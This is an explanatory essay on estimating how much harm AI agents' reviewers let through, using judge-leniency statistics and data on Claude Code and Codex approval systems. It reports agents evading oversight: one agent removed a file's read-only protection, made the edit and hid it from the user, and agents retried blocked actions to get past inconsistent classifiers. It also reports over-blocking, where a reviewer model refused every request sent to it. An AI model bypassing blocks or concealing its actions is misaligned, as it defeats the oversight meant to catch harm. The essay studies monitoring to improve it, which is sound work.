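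### A harm rate below zero

Suppose the company randomly assigns 10,000 actions to a nervous reviewer and another 10,000 to an expert. The nervous reviewer approves 9,000, of which 60 do harm. The expert approves 9,500, of which 50 do harm. The marginal harm rate is then:

(50 − 60) ÷ (9,500 − 9,000) = −2%

This is impossible, so if assignment was random and exclusion holds, the nervous reviewer must have approved at least 10 harmful actions that the expert would have blocked. The two might overlap like this:

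| Who would approve the action | Actions | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8,700 | 30 | 0.3% |
| Only the nervous reviewer | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Only the expert | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Neither | 200 | Unknown | Unknown |

The formula subtracts the 300 actions that only the nervous reviewer would approve, and their 30 harms, from the expert's 800 actions and 20 harms. The company can't see this because its logs contain only each reviewer's totals.

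Comparing error costs doesn't require monotonicity, so it can still show which reviewer is better. The expert misses 10 fewer harms and makes 510 fewer false blocks, and so is better however the company weighs the two errors. With real counts, though, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 harms in the wrong direction. Each reviewer would have to handle about 42,000 actions before a 95% confidence interval for a gap of this size excluded zero.

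### A wrong answer that looks plausible

Differences in skill don't always produce an impossible number. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) describes three judges who each decide whether 1,000 randomly assigned defendants are liable for negligence. In each group, 600 defendants were negligent and 400 were careful. Judge 1 gets 5% of cases wrong, judge 2 30% and judge 3 45%, and each judge's error rate is the same for negligent and careful defendants.

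In the example, a researcher wants to know how a finding of liability affects people's later behavior. 80% of the negligent defendants will be negligent again whatever the judge decides. A careful defendant has a 10% chance of being negligent later, which rises to 20% after a wrongful finding of liability. Findings of liability therefore don't make anyone more careful, and they make some people less careful.

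| Judge | Negligent people found liable | Careful people found liable | All found liable | Later negligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 20 | 590 | 522 |
| 2 | 420 | 120 | 540 | 532 |
| 3 | 330 | 180 | 510 | 538 |

Judge 1 finds 50 more people liable than judge 2, and 10 fewer of judge 1's defendants are negligent later. Dividing −10 by 50 gives −20%. Judges 2 and 3 differ by 30 findings and 6 later cases, which also gives −20%. Judge 1's defendants do better because judge 1 wrongly punishes fewer careful people, but the researcher would conclude that a finding of liability lowers the chance of later negligence by 20 percentage points. The error is hard to notice because punishment might well deter people and every pair of judges gives the same estimate.

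Mungan notes that the estimate has the wrong sign even if very few defendants are careful. But it also gets closer to zero. If only 2% were careful, it would be about −0.2 percentage points, and few researchers would base a policy on an estimate that small.

In this example, the most accurate judge finds the most people liable because most defendants are negligent. When most cases are harmless, as with agents' actions, the less accurate reviewer is the stricter one. Suppose 2% of actions are harmful. A reviewer who misjudges 5% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones will block 6.8% of all actions and miss 10 harms in 10,000. A reviewer who misjudges 10% of each will block 11.6% and miss 20, but the company might think this reviewer is more careful because they block more actions.

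### What tests can detect

Frandsen and colleagues test exclusion and monotonicity together. If both hold, two reviewers with the same approval rate would approve the same actions, so their harm counts should match apart from chance. If their approval rates differ, the range of possible outcomes limits how much their average outcomes can differ. A company's data would fail the test if, say, two reviewers both approved 9,000 actions and one had 40 harms and the other 100, but the failure wouldn't show which assumption is wrong.

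The general form of the test would miss both violations above. It allows for decisions that raise or lower the outcome, so the nervous reviewer and the expert, who differ by 500 approvals and only 10 harms, are well within its limits. Mungan's three judges also pass, because they fall on a straight line with a modest slope.

*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) extracts more information from the same data by counting each combination of decision and outcome separately. If a lenient reviewer approves everything that a stricter one would, the lenient reviewer must have at least as many harmful approvals and at least as many harmless ones. The expert approves more actions than the nervous reviewer but has fewer harmful approvals, so with enough data this test would detect the violation.

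It would also detect the violation among the three judges. Mungan's figures imply that 210 of the people judge 3 finds liable are careful later, compared with 130 for judge 1. That is impossible if judge 1 would find liable everyone whom judge 3 finds liable. Mungan is right that violations are often hard to see, but these counts show this one, even though the ratio alone does not.

Coulibaly and colleagues also prove that no test can do better with the same data. When the counts satisfy their conditions, some set of reviewers who obey all the assumptions could have produced them, but the actual reviewers may still violate those assumptions. The strict and lenient reviewers in the main example have a marginal harm rate of 10%. Suppose the strict reviewer would approve 100 of the 200 actions that the lenient one blocks, and 30 of those 100 are harmful. The totals stay the same only if the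 lenient reviewer approves 900 actions that the strict one would block, 110 of them harmful. The harm rate among those 900 is 12.2%, but the formula still gives 10%, and no test of the logs could reveal the difference.

Across all overlaps consistent with the two logs, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 14.3%. The range is this narrow only because the lenient reviewer blocks so few actions.

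### Average monotonicity

Since strict monotonicity is so demanding, Frandsen and colleagues propose a weaker condition, average monotonicity. Let w(j) be the share of actions that go to reviewer j, and let a bar denote the average over reviewers, weighted by these shares. The condition is that for every action:

Σ w(j) × [p(j) − p̄] × [D(j) − D̄] ≥ 0

p(j) is reviewer j's overall approval rate, and D(j) is 1 if reviewer j would approve the action and 0 otherwise. In words, the reviewers who would approve an action must have an average approval rate at least as high as those who would block it.

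The company's three reviewers approve 98%, 95% and 90% of actions. An action that only the middle reviewer would approve violates strict monotonicity but passes the weaker condition, because that reviewer's approval rate of 95% is above the other two's average of 94%. An action that only the middle reviewer would block fails the weaker condition, because the two who would approve it have a lower average approval rate than the one who would block it.

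If every action passes, the standard estimate that pools all reviewers (9.8% in the company's case) is an average of harm rates among actions on which reviewers disagree, with no action counted negatively. The separate rates of 8% and 13.3% still require strict monotonicity, because each compares only two reviewers, and with two reviewers the average and strict versions are the same. An analyst who wants to extend the rising trend to the last 200 actions therefore needs the strict version.

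*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) describes two situations in which the weaker condition holds. In the first, individual decisions may vary by chance, but the more lenient of any two reviewers is at least as likely as the other to approve any given action. In the second, reviewers of equal skill differ only in leniency, and there are many reviewers whose skill is unrelated to their strictness, so their mistakes average out. A company with three reviewers can't count on the second situation because it has too few for mistakes to average out reliably.

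The condition may fail when skill and strictness are correlated. Mungan proves that it fails whenever the evidence is symmetric and judges have no strong presumption. Evidence is symmetric when harmful cases produce signs of harm as often, and as strongly, as harmless cases produce signs of being harmless. A presumption is the decision a judge makes by default, in the absence of evidence. Judges without strong presumptions differ in how much they approve mainly because they differ in accuracy. If they also differ greatly in their presumptions, the condition may hold, because a judge with a stronger presumption of innocence will release more people of every kind.

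Reviewers of agents usually presume that an action is fine. It matters whether they differ more in how strongly they presume this or in how well they spot danger. Mungan gives an exact formula for this comparison, but it assumes that presumptions of harm are as common as presumptions of innocence, which is unrealistic for reviewers of agents.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan and colleagues found that skill and strictness were correlated among radiologists in US veterans' hospitals. They studied 4,663,840 chest X-rays taken in the emergency departments of 104 hospital groups between 1999 and 2015 and read by 3,199 radiologists. Radiologists help decide whether a patient has pneumonia and should get antibiotics. Once a patient takes antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, so a diagnosis hides the outcome just as a block does. The study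 counts a miss when a patient goes home without a diagnosis and receives one within the next ten days.

X-rays generally go to whoever is on call, so the researchers compared radiologists at the same place, adjusting for the hour, day and month. To check that the assignment of X-rays was close to random, they looked at 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders. Radiologists who made more diagnoses had slightly sicker patients, but the difference was negligible in 44 hospital groups where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists.

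If radiologists differed only in strictness, 100 extra diagnoses would prevent between 0 and 100 misses. Instead, radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more. This pattern was stronger in the 44 balanced groups, and it held under all 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics tried as controls. Miss rates also varied widely among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate. A radiologist at the 90th percentile had a miss rate 0.7 percentage points higher than one at the 10th.

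The usual leniency design, applied to these data, implies that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients *more* likely to come back with untreated pneumonia. Yet the data passed the common informal checks for monotonicity, which are checks of whether radiologists who diagnose more overall also diagnose more within each recorded group of patients. The radiologists also differed in how well they could tell who was ill, and no recorded characteristic captures that.

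To separate skill from strictness, Chan and colleagues first compare radiologists in pairs. If one radiologist diagnoses more patients than another and also misses more, a difference in strictness can't explain it, so the first must be less skilled (assuming that the two can be ranked at all). By the same reasoning, the nervous reviewer is less skilled than the expert. A radiologist is also less skilled if they diagnose 10 fewer patients and miss 15 more, because the 10 fewer diagnoses can explain at most 10 of the extra misses. If they diagnose 10 fewer and miss between 0 and 10 more, we can't tell from the data which of the two is more skilled. The same is true of the company's strict and lenient reviewers, since the lenient one blocks 800 fewer actions and has 80 more misses.

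To measure skill rather than just rank it, the researchers needed a model. Each patient has an underlying severity, and has pneumonia if it exceeds some level. The radiologist sees a noisy signal of severity and diagnoses pneumonia if the signal is above a cutoff. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the true severity. The radiologist sets the cutoff to minimize:

unnecessary diagnoses + β × misses

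where β is how bad the radiologist considers a miss relative to an unnecessary diagnosis. For a given skill, moving the cutoff traces out a curve of possible diagnosis and miss rates. Curves for different skills never cross, so a radiologist's two rates show which curve they are on, and their position on the curve gives β.

| | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (correlation with true severity) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
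| Badness of a miss relative to an unnecessary diagnosis | 5.6 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

Giving every radiologist the average skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same β would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and would not significantly change the variation in miss rates. These percentages depend on the model, which assumes that severity and signals follow normal distributions. The finding that radiologists differ in skill doesn't depend on the model, because it follows from the positive relationship between diagnoses and misses.

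According to the model, less skilled radiologists diagnose more because they can't easily tell who is ill and they consider a miss nearly seven times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Their caution makes sense, and the model predicts that forcing everyone to use the same cutoff would do more harm than good. A company that told its nervous reviewer to block only as often as the expert could make the same mistake, since the nervous reviewer might then miss even more.

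### Limiting how often reviewers may disagree

If tests can't rule out differences in skill, an analyst can ask how large those differences would have to be to change a decision. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, do this for policies such as telling strict judges to release as many people as lenient ones. Their limit on disagreement is:

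P(strict reviewer blocks | lenient reviewer approves) ≤ δ

where the strict reviewer is already following the new policy. If δ is zero, the two reviewers approve exactly the same actions once their approval rates match. A larger δ lets the strict reviewer choose different ones.

Suppose the company tells its strict reviewer to approve 800 more actions, raising the total from 9,000 to 9,800, the same as the lenient reviewer's. If the two reviewers agree perfectly, this adds 80 harms. If they disagree on some actions, each harmful action that the strict reviewer still blocks lowers that number, and each harmful action that the strict reviewer approves but the lenient one would have blocked raises it.

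| Lenient reviewer's approvals that the strict one would still block | Added harms | Harm rate among the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10% |
| Up to 29 | 51 to 109 | 6% to 14% |
| Up to 100 | 0 to 180 | 0% to 23% |
| No limit | 0 to 280 | 0% to 35% |

If the company considers one harm as bad as 20 false blocks, the change is worthwhile only if it adds 38 harms or fewer. The company should therefore keep the strict reviewer as they are. This conclusion holds as long as the two reviewers would disagree on no more than 41 of the lenient reviewer's 9,800 approvals. Because harm is so rare, even a disagreement rate of half a percent would put it in doubt.

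Kolesár and colleagues estimated a realistic limit from data on appeal court judges in São Paulo, where at least three judges rule on each case. Disagreement rates don't carry over directly between settings, because two reviewers who each approve 99% of cases can disagree on at most 2% of them. The researchers therefore modeled each judge as scoring a case and releasing the person if the score is high enough. The São Paulo data imply a correlation of 0.989 between the scores of lenient and stricter judges. At a 98% approval rate, the same correlation would mean about 29 disagreements in each direction per 10,000 actions (second row of the table).

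That may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that judges on a panel decide as they would alone, and colleagues who discuss a case may agree more often than strangers would. Mungan cites an analysis of panels by the researcher who supplied the São Paulo data. The analysis found that 4% to 11% of cases may violate average monotonicity, but that the resulting bias would probably be small.

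Kolesár and colleagues applied their method to the New York bail data that Arnold and colleagues used. They considered a quota that would require 90% of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient tenth. Without a limit on disagreement, the misconduct rate among the additional people released could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With the São Paulo limit, the rate is between 45% and 58% for Black defendants and between 36% and 77% for white defendants, before allowing for sampling error.

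Their method gave less support to a study of 67,060 nonviolent misdemeanor cases in Suffolk County, Massachusetts. That study concluded that dropping more cases, as the most lenient prosecutors do, would probably reduce later criminal complaints. The test by Frandsen and colleagues had rejected monotonicity in three of the nine courts. With no limit on disagreement between prosecutors, the share of defendants with a new complaint could change by anywhere from −9 to +9 percentage points if stricter prosecutors dropped as many cases as the most lenient tenth. Ruling out a rise in complaints requires assuming a correlation of 0.998 between prosecutors' scores, well above the São Paulo figure. A more believable correlation of 0.972 is enough if one also assumes that the effect of dropping a case doesn't differ too much between the defendants on whom prosecutors disagree.

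Some conclusions don't require limiting how reviewers differ. When the outcome of blocking an action is already known, as in bail, Kolesár and colleagues prove that assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow the range of possible effects. By combining the bounds from every New York judge, they found that if judges released everyone, between 32% and 44% of Black defendants and between 28% and 39% of white defendants would commit misconduct. These ranges are narrower than the ones Arnold and colleagues reported without extrapolation, and narrow enough to confirm, without choosing an extrapolation curve, that judges treated Black and white defendants of equal risk differently.

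### Panels of AI models

A company might use several AI models as reviewers and send each action to one of them at random. If the reviewers are one model with several cutoffs on the same risk score, monotonicity holds. It may not hold for models from different developers. One may be better at recognizing leaked passwords and another at recognizing dangerous database commands, so each will approve some harmful actions that the other would block. An analyst who treats them as points on a single scale of strictness could get an impossible marginal harm rate, such as −2%, or a plausible one that is just as wrong.

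Unlike with judges, the company can ask all of its models about every action. It can record all their answers and let one model, chosen at random, decide. It then doesn't need data from São Paulo judges to estimate how often its reviewers disagree, and it doesn't need the ratio either. It can measure the harm rate among actions that model A would approve and model B would block by looking at the ones A decided, since those actions ran.

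Suppose the nervous reviewer and the expert are both models. The company could then estimate every row of the table of overlaps except the last, and use those rows to evaluate a panel of the two. If both models had to approve, 8,700 actions would run and 30 would do harm. Compared with the expert model alone, this panel would prevent 20 harms and block 780 more harmless actions, or 39 for every harm prevented. If either model's approval were enough, 9,800 actions would run and 80 would do harm.

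These estimates require each model to judge actions without seeing the other models' answers. The company must also record the answers at the time, since an updated model might answer differently.

A panel helps more when its members make different mistakes. In the model of radiologists, pairing them at random and combining their signals would close 35% of the gap between current performance and perfect diagnosis. Chan and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because it assumes the two radiologists' errors are unrelated. AI models trained on similar data probably share many errors. Harms that all of them missed will appear in the log, but if they all wrongly block an action, the mistake will go undetected because the log has no outcome for it.

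## Whether the assumptions hold for AI agents that ask permission

The company with three reviewers assigned actions to them at random, discovered every harm and could treat a blocked action as harmless. Companies that run real coding agents can't assume that any of these conditions hold. As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply a leniency design to the approval of AI agents' actions. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It discusses systems in which a model that is cheap to run decides which of an agent's proposed actions to execute and then learns from the results. It points out that this model censors its own training data, but it doesn't use differences between reviewers to recover the missing outcomes. Whether that would work depends on how existing products review actions.

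### How Claude Code and Codex decide

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to a classifier, which is a language model with instructions about what to block. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review, and so do actions that the user's own rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because users can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

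The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it approves, the action runs; otherwise, the second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. Without this material, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job or branch a command would delete.

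Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs approval only to cross those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option to have a second Codex agent decide whether to approve these requests. This reviewer sees the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their results. After a denial, Codex gives the first agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the first agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

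*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

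Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 actions it reviewed (99%) and blocked seven, so the total number of harmful actions is at most seven more than the number it missed. But its detection rate remains very uncertain. If exactly one approved action did harm, the detection rate could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the blocked actions would have done harm, to 87.5% (seven of eight), if all of them would have.

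*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the records a company can export: users' prompts, approval decisions, command results, and the network requests that Codex allowed or denied. A command's result is what it returned to the agent, which may not reveal any damage. At OpenAI, the first sign of trouble may be an alert from security software on an employee's computer. The security team then uses the Codex logs to work out what the user wanted and what the agent did. To label approved actions as harmful or harmless, an analyst therefore has to combine at least the Codex logs and the security alerts, and will probably count an action as harmless if it raised no alert.

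### Users review their own agents

When users approve actions themselves, each user normally reviews only their own agent. Their approval rates don't measure how strict they are, because no two users receive comparable requests.

The same user may also be strict with some actions and lenient with others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people check an agent depends on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. If people check dangerous actions more closely, their strictness is related to risk and therefore isn't a valid instrument.

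Users can also choose whether to have a reviewer. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. Some of these users may be working on disposable test machines and others on servers that customers depend on. A comparison of sessions with and without review therefore partly reflects differences in the users and their work.

A change of default is more promising, because users don't choose its date. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on four Claude Code plans from August 14, 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release extended this to every plan. An analyst could compare harm before and after August 14, then subtract any change over the same weeks on plans that still defaulted to manual approval. This assumes that, without the new default, harm would have changed equally on all plans.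 It would also measure only the average effect of the new default, because users who had already chosen a default kept it.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind could show only whether auto mode as a whole leads to less harm than manual approval. Auto mode also scans the results of commands for hostile instructions and warns the agent about them, which can prevent harm without blocking anything. The comparison therefore wouldn't give a marginal harm rate for the actions that one approves and the other blocks.

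Giving two products the same tasks doesn't solve the problem either, because their agents can still send the reviewers quite different actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave 128 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, another coding agent. The tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, and the researchers knew which items the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's agent sent its reviewer 76 actions, of which 24 were out of scope, meaning they affected other items. Codex's agent sent 200, of which 84 were out of scope.

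### Where differences in strictness could come from

If a product sends every action to one classifier with one threshold, evaluators can't calculate a marginal harm rate because there are no lenient and strict reviewers to compare.

A single classifier has one advantage over a judge, because it decides from text that the company can store, and an analyst with that text has all the information the classifier had. But if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, it blocks some kinds of action every time and their outcomes are never recorded, as with cancers in men below the PSA threshold.

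Classifiers don't always give the same answer to the same request. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. A company could use this inconsistency by running the classifier repeatedly on each stored request to estimate its chance of approval. Among all requests with a 40% chance, only luck determined which ones ran. The company can therefore use the weighting method discussed earlier, counting each approved request 2.5 times, without the risk that the reviewer had private information. This method can't help with actions that the classifier blocks every time, which probably include many of the most dangerous.

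Inconsistency also makes a reviewer easier to get past. If the classifier blocks an action half the time and its decisions on repeated attempts are independent, an agent that tries three times has an 87.5% chance of getting the action approved.

Using different models could provide larger differences in strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested language models as graders of other models' answers. Switching models changed accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points but leniency by 23.2 points, and more detailed instructions made the graders stricter. A leniency design needs graders like these, which differ in strictness but are about equally accurate. However, models that review agents' actions may differ more in skill. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same 227 actions under a common procedure, and the models approved between 29% and 87% of the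 out-of-scope actions. Even the setting that best distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorized ones blocked 30% of the authorized actions.

A change of model can also alter strictness by accident. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual reviewer with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Approvals of out-of-scope actions fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 because of these refusals, not because the new model was better at judging the actions. On another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 authorized actions. An accident like this would create a large difference in approval rates, but if it affected all users on the same day, an analyst would still have to separate its effect from everything else that changed. Assigning models to sessions at random would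 avoid this problem.

Auto mode contains a pair of reviewers that satisfies monotonicity by design. The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so the full system approves everything the first stage alone would approve, and more. In Anthropic's tests on employees' real commands, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, so it released about 810 of every 10,000 harmless actions. If Anthropic keeps both verdicts, it can count how many released actions did harm without random assignment or the ratio. But it has no outcomes for actions that both stages block.

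### What happens after a block

We have mostly assumed that a blocked action does no harm, but agents keep working after a block. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. Each alternative is a new action with its own risks.

Some agents retry denied actions. In a test of *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' actions against formal rules, one small model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 distinct actions. When denials came with explanations, the same model made 144 blocked attempts at 104 actions. Across all models tested, explanations raised the share of denied actions that agents later completed after meeting the missing requirement from 5.5% to 9.1%. A reviewer's measured block rate therefore depends partly on how often the agent retries and what feedback it receives.

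Other agents bypass the block. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that couldn't edit a read-only file. The agent removed the protection, made the edit and never told the user.

If blocked agents sometimes cause the same harm by another route, the marginal harm rate measures how often approval adds harm, rather than how often the approved actions are harmful. The middle reviewer in our example approves 500 actions that the strict one blocks, 40 of them harmful. Suppose that in 10 of those 40 cases, the strict reviewer's agent does the same damage another way. The difference in recorded harms falls from 40 to 30, and the ratio falls from 8% to 6%. Of the 500 actions, 8% were still harmful, but approving them added harm in only 6% of cases, which is the more useful number for a company deciding how strict to be.

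Another problem is that reviewers may say different things when they block an action. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that exclusion would be doubtful for patent examiners who also gave firms advice, and reviewers of agents often give advice. One user might deny a command with the message "use the test database", while another only clicks "deny". Even if both users block the same actions, the first user's agent may later do less harm. The ratio would wrongly attribute this difference in harm to the actions they approved. A company could avoid the problem by using the same message for every denial, but agents would then lose useful advice.

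Earlier decisions also affect which actions come up for review later. Suppose the company has two identical sessions and randomly assigns one to the strict reviewer and the other to the lenient reviewer. After the first disagreement, the lenient reviewer's agent has deleted the branches and moved on, while the strict reviewer's agent is asking to try something else, so their later actions aren't comparable. The company can still compare the total harm in the sessions assigned to each reviewer, because the sessions were alike at the start. But if it divides the difference in harm by the difference in approvals, the result no longer describes a definite group of actions.

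In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) show how much it can matter what happens after a block. They ran an agent with a guardrail called AttriGuard on 14 tasks. In the runs where outside text conflicted with the user's instructions, AttriGuard blocked 13 of the unauthorized actions they tracked, and in 12 of those cases the agent then did what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorized actions, and in all nine cases the user's request was left undone. They also found a fault in the version they tested that could let the agent's next actions run unchecked after a block. Across all runs with AttriGuard on, 18 of 168 sensitive actions skipped the usual check this way.

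Some blocked actions eventually run. A Codex user can override a denial for one retry, although the reviewer can still refuse it. This gives the company outcomes for some actions that Auto-review initially blocked, but users will tend to retry the ones they believe are safe. If the company treated these actions as typical of all blocked actions, it would overestimate the number of false blocks.

### Actions that never reach the reviewer

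Auto-review checked only 720 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. Suppose that 5 of those 720 were harmful and that it blocked 4, for a detection rate of 80%. If another 5 harmful actions ran inside the sandbox without review, the product as a whole would have stopped only 4 out of 10, or 40%. A company that wants to know how safe its agents are needs the rate for the whole product, which it can't calculate from the reviewer's decisions.

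Users' rules remove more actions from review. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, although auto mode ignores the broadest ones. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Users may be paying less attention to prompts, as Anthropic suggests, but plans may also give them more to disagree with. The 97% excludes everything users had already allowed by rule, so it would change if they wrote different rules, even if their judgment stayed the same.

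A trial of such rules shows how to separate this selection from a real difference in behavior. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages. One group decided on every action. Another group first wrote rules for when the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete things or read private data. They could allow each of these always, never or only after asking.

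When the assistant asked the rule-writers about one of the seven actions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. This comparison is unfair to the rule-writers, because their "never" rules had already blocked 31 actions, so they had fewer chances to say no. But Yan also recorded what happened to all 245 of these actions in the rule-writing group. People approved 133, rules allowed another 15, and the assistant therefore carried out 148, or 60%. Selection explains about 6 points of the 26-point gap in approval rates. The other 20 points remain when every action counts, so the people who wrote rules did let more overreach through. (Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, to make the groups more equal in size.)

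Automatic systems can also send the wrong actions to their reviewers. AttriGuard compares each proposed action with what the agent would do if outside text had less influence. If the two match exactly, the action runs. Otherwise, it may go to a second check. Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard 240 times on authorized actions and 240 times on similar unauthorized ones.

| | Authorized | Unauthorized |
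|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Reached the second check | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the second check | 112 (66%) | 86 (85%) |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

AttriGuard blocked fewer unauthorized actions in total, although it looks stricter if only the second check is considered. The difference in totals could be due to chance, since the tests were repetitions of only 24 cases, but there is no sign in the totals that AttriGuard was stricter.

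The agent also determines what its reviewer sees. *Ajar* (2026) set out to compare several safety systems on the same list of actions, but it could score auto mode only on actions that Claude proposed, and Claude never proposed one of the variants. When Yang and colleagues rewrote their 128 tasks to state exactly what the agent could change, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 new runs. This was good for safety, but those runs couldn't be used to measure how many dangerous actions the reviewers would miss.

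### What the published figures can show

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several figures about their reviewers' performance on real work, and each depends on how the company chose the cases.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, so it would rarely interrupt people who want to go ahead. This doesn't show that Auto-review is accurate, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The other 0.9% could be false blocks, or dangerous requests that users shouldn't have approved. OpenAI could investigate by checking what these actions did, since they ran after users approved them. This would be a form of contraction, with the users as the lenient reviewer.

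Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorized. Each action had been denied by an employee or flagged afterwards. Auto mode approved about 9 of them. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If there were one unnoticed action for every noticed one, and auto mode would approve 60% of the unnoticed ones, its true miss rate would be about 38%. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should see, so the miss rate on new cases may be higher.

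By comparison, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in the tests by Yang and colleagues. That figure doesn't depend on anyone noticing the actions, but the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across all three products, 132 broke only rules that were missing from both the user's request and the results of earlier commands. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's reviewer approved 8% of the same actions. Its miss rate in ordinary use depends on how often users omit such rules, which neither test measured.

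The comparison that comes closest to measuring real harm uses Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade the severity of any harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed it to use their data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and as unintended if the user hadn't explicitly asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious unintended harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

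These are rates among flagged sessions, so we can't use them to determine which mode causes more harm overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto mode sessions would involve serious harm. The ranking reverses if auto mode sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual sessions. A difference that large may be unlikely, but Anthropic could rule it out by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged.

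Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default, and those who switched it on may have been more experienced or have had different work to do. Anthropic found the same direction at every level of severity it tested, so the result doesn't depend on where it drew the line for serious harm. But selection into flagged sessions and the choice of mode could still affect the comparison at every level. The result is some evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval, and much weaker evidence that it is safer by a factor of two or more. Anthropic avoided both problems in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers by planting commands known to be dangerous, though the results apply to those commands and conditions.

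### Harms that people notice late or not at all

We have also assumed that people discover every harm from an approved action. Suppose they discover only half, whoever the reviewer was. The lenient reviewer then missed 240 harms instead of 120, and the strict reviewer missed 80 instead of 40. The strict reviewer therefore prevents 160 more harms and makes 640 more false blocks, rather than 720. Our earlier calculation found that the strict reviewer is worthwhile if one harm is worse than nine false blocks. The correct threshold would be four, so a company that ignores undiscovered harm would tend to be too lenient.

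Incomplete records of harm are a bigger problem when people discover a larger share of the harm under one reviewer than under another. Someone who approves each command is probably watching the agent and may notice a mistake quickly, while someone who leaves the agent to an automatic reviewer may not look until the next day. If both reviewers miss 100 harms, but people discover 60 under manual approval and 30 under automatic review, the automatic reviewer will appear to miss half as many. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer affects whether people discover harm as well as which actions are approved.

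Delay causes a similar error when a company compares an old reviewer with a new one. If most harms take a month to discover, a reviewer introduced last week will have almost no recorded harms. The company should count harms over the same period after each action, such as 60 days, and wait until that period has passed for every action it compares. A longer period catches more harm but delays the comparison, perhaps until after the company has replaced both reviewers.

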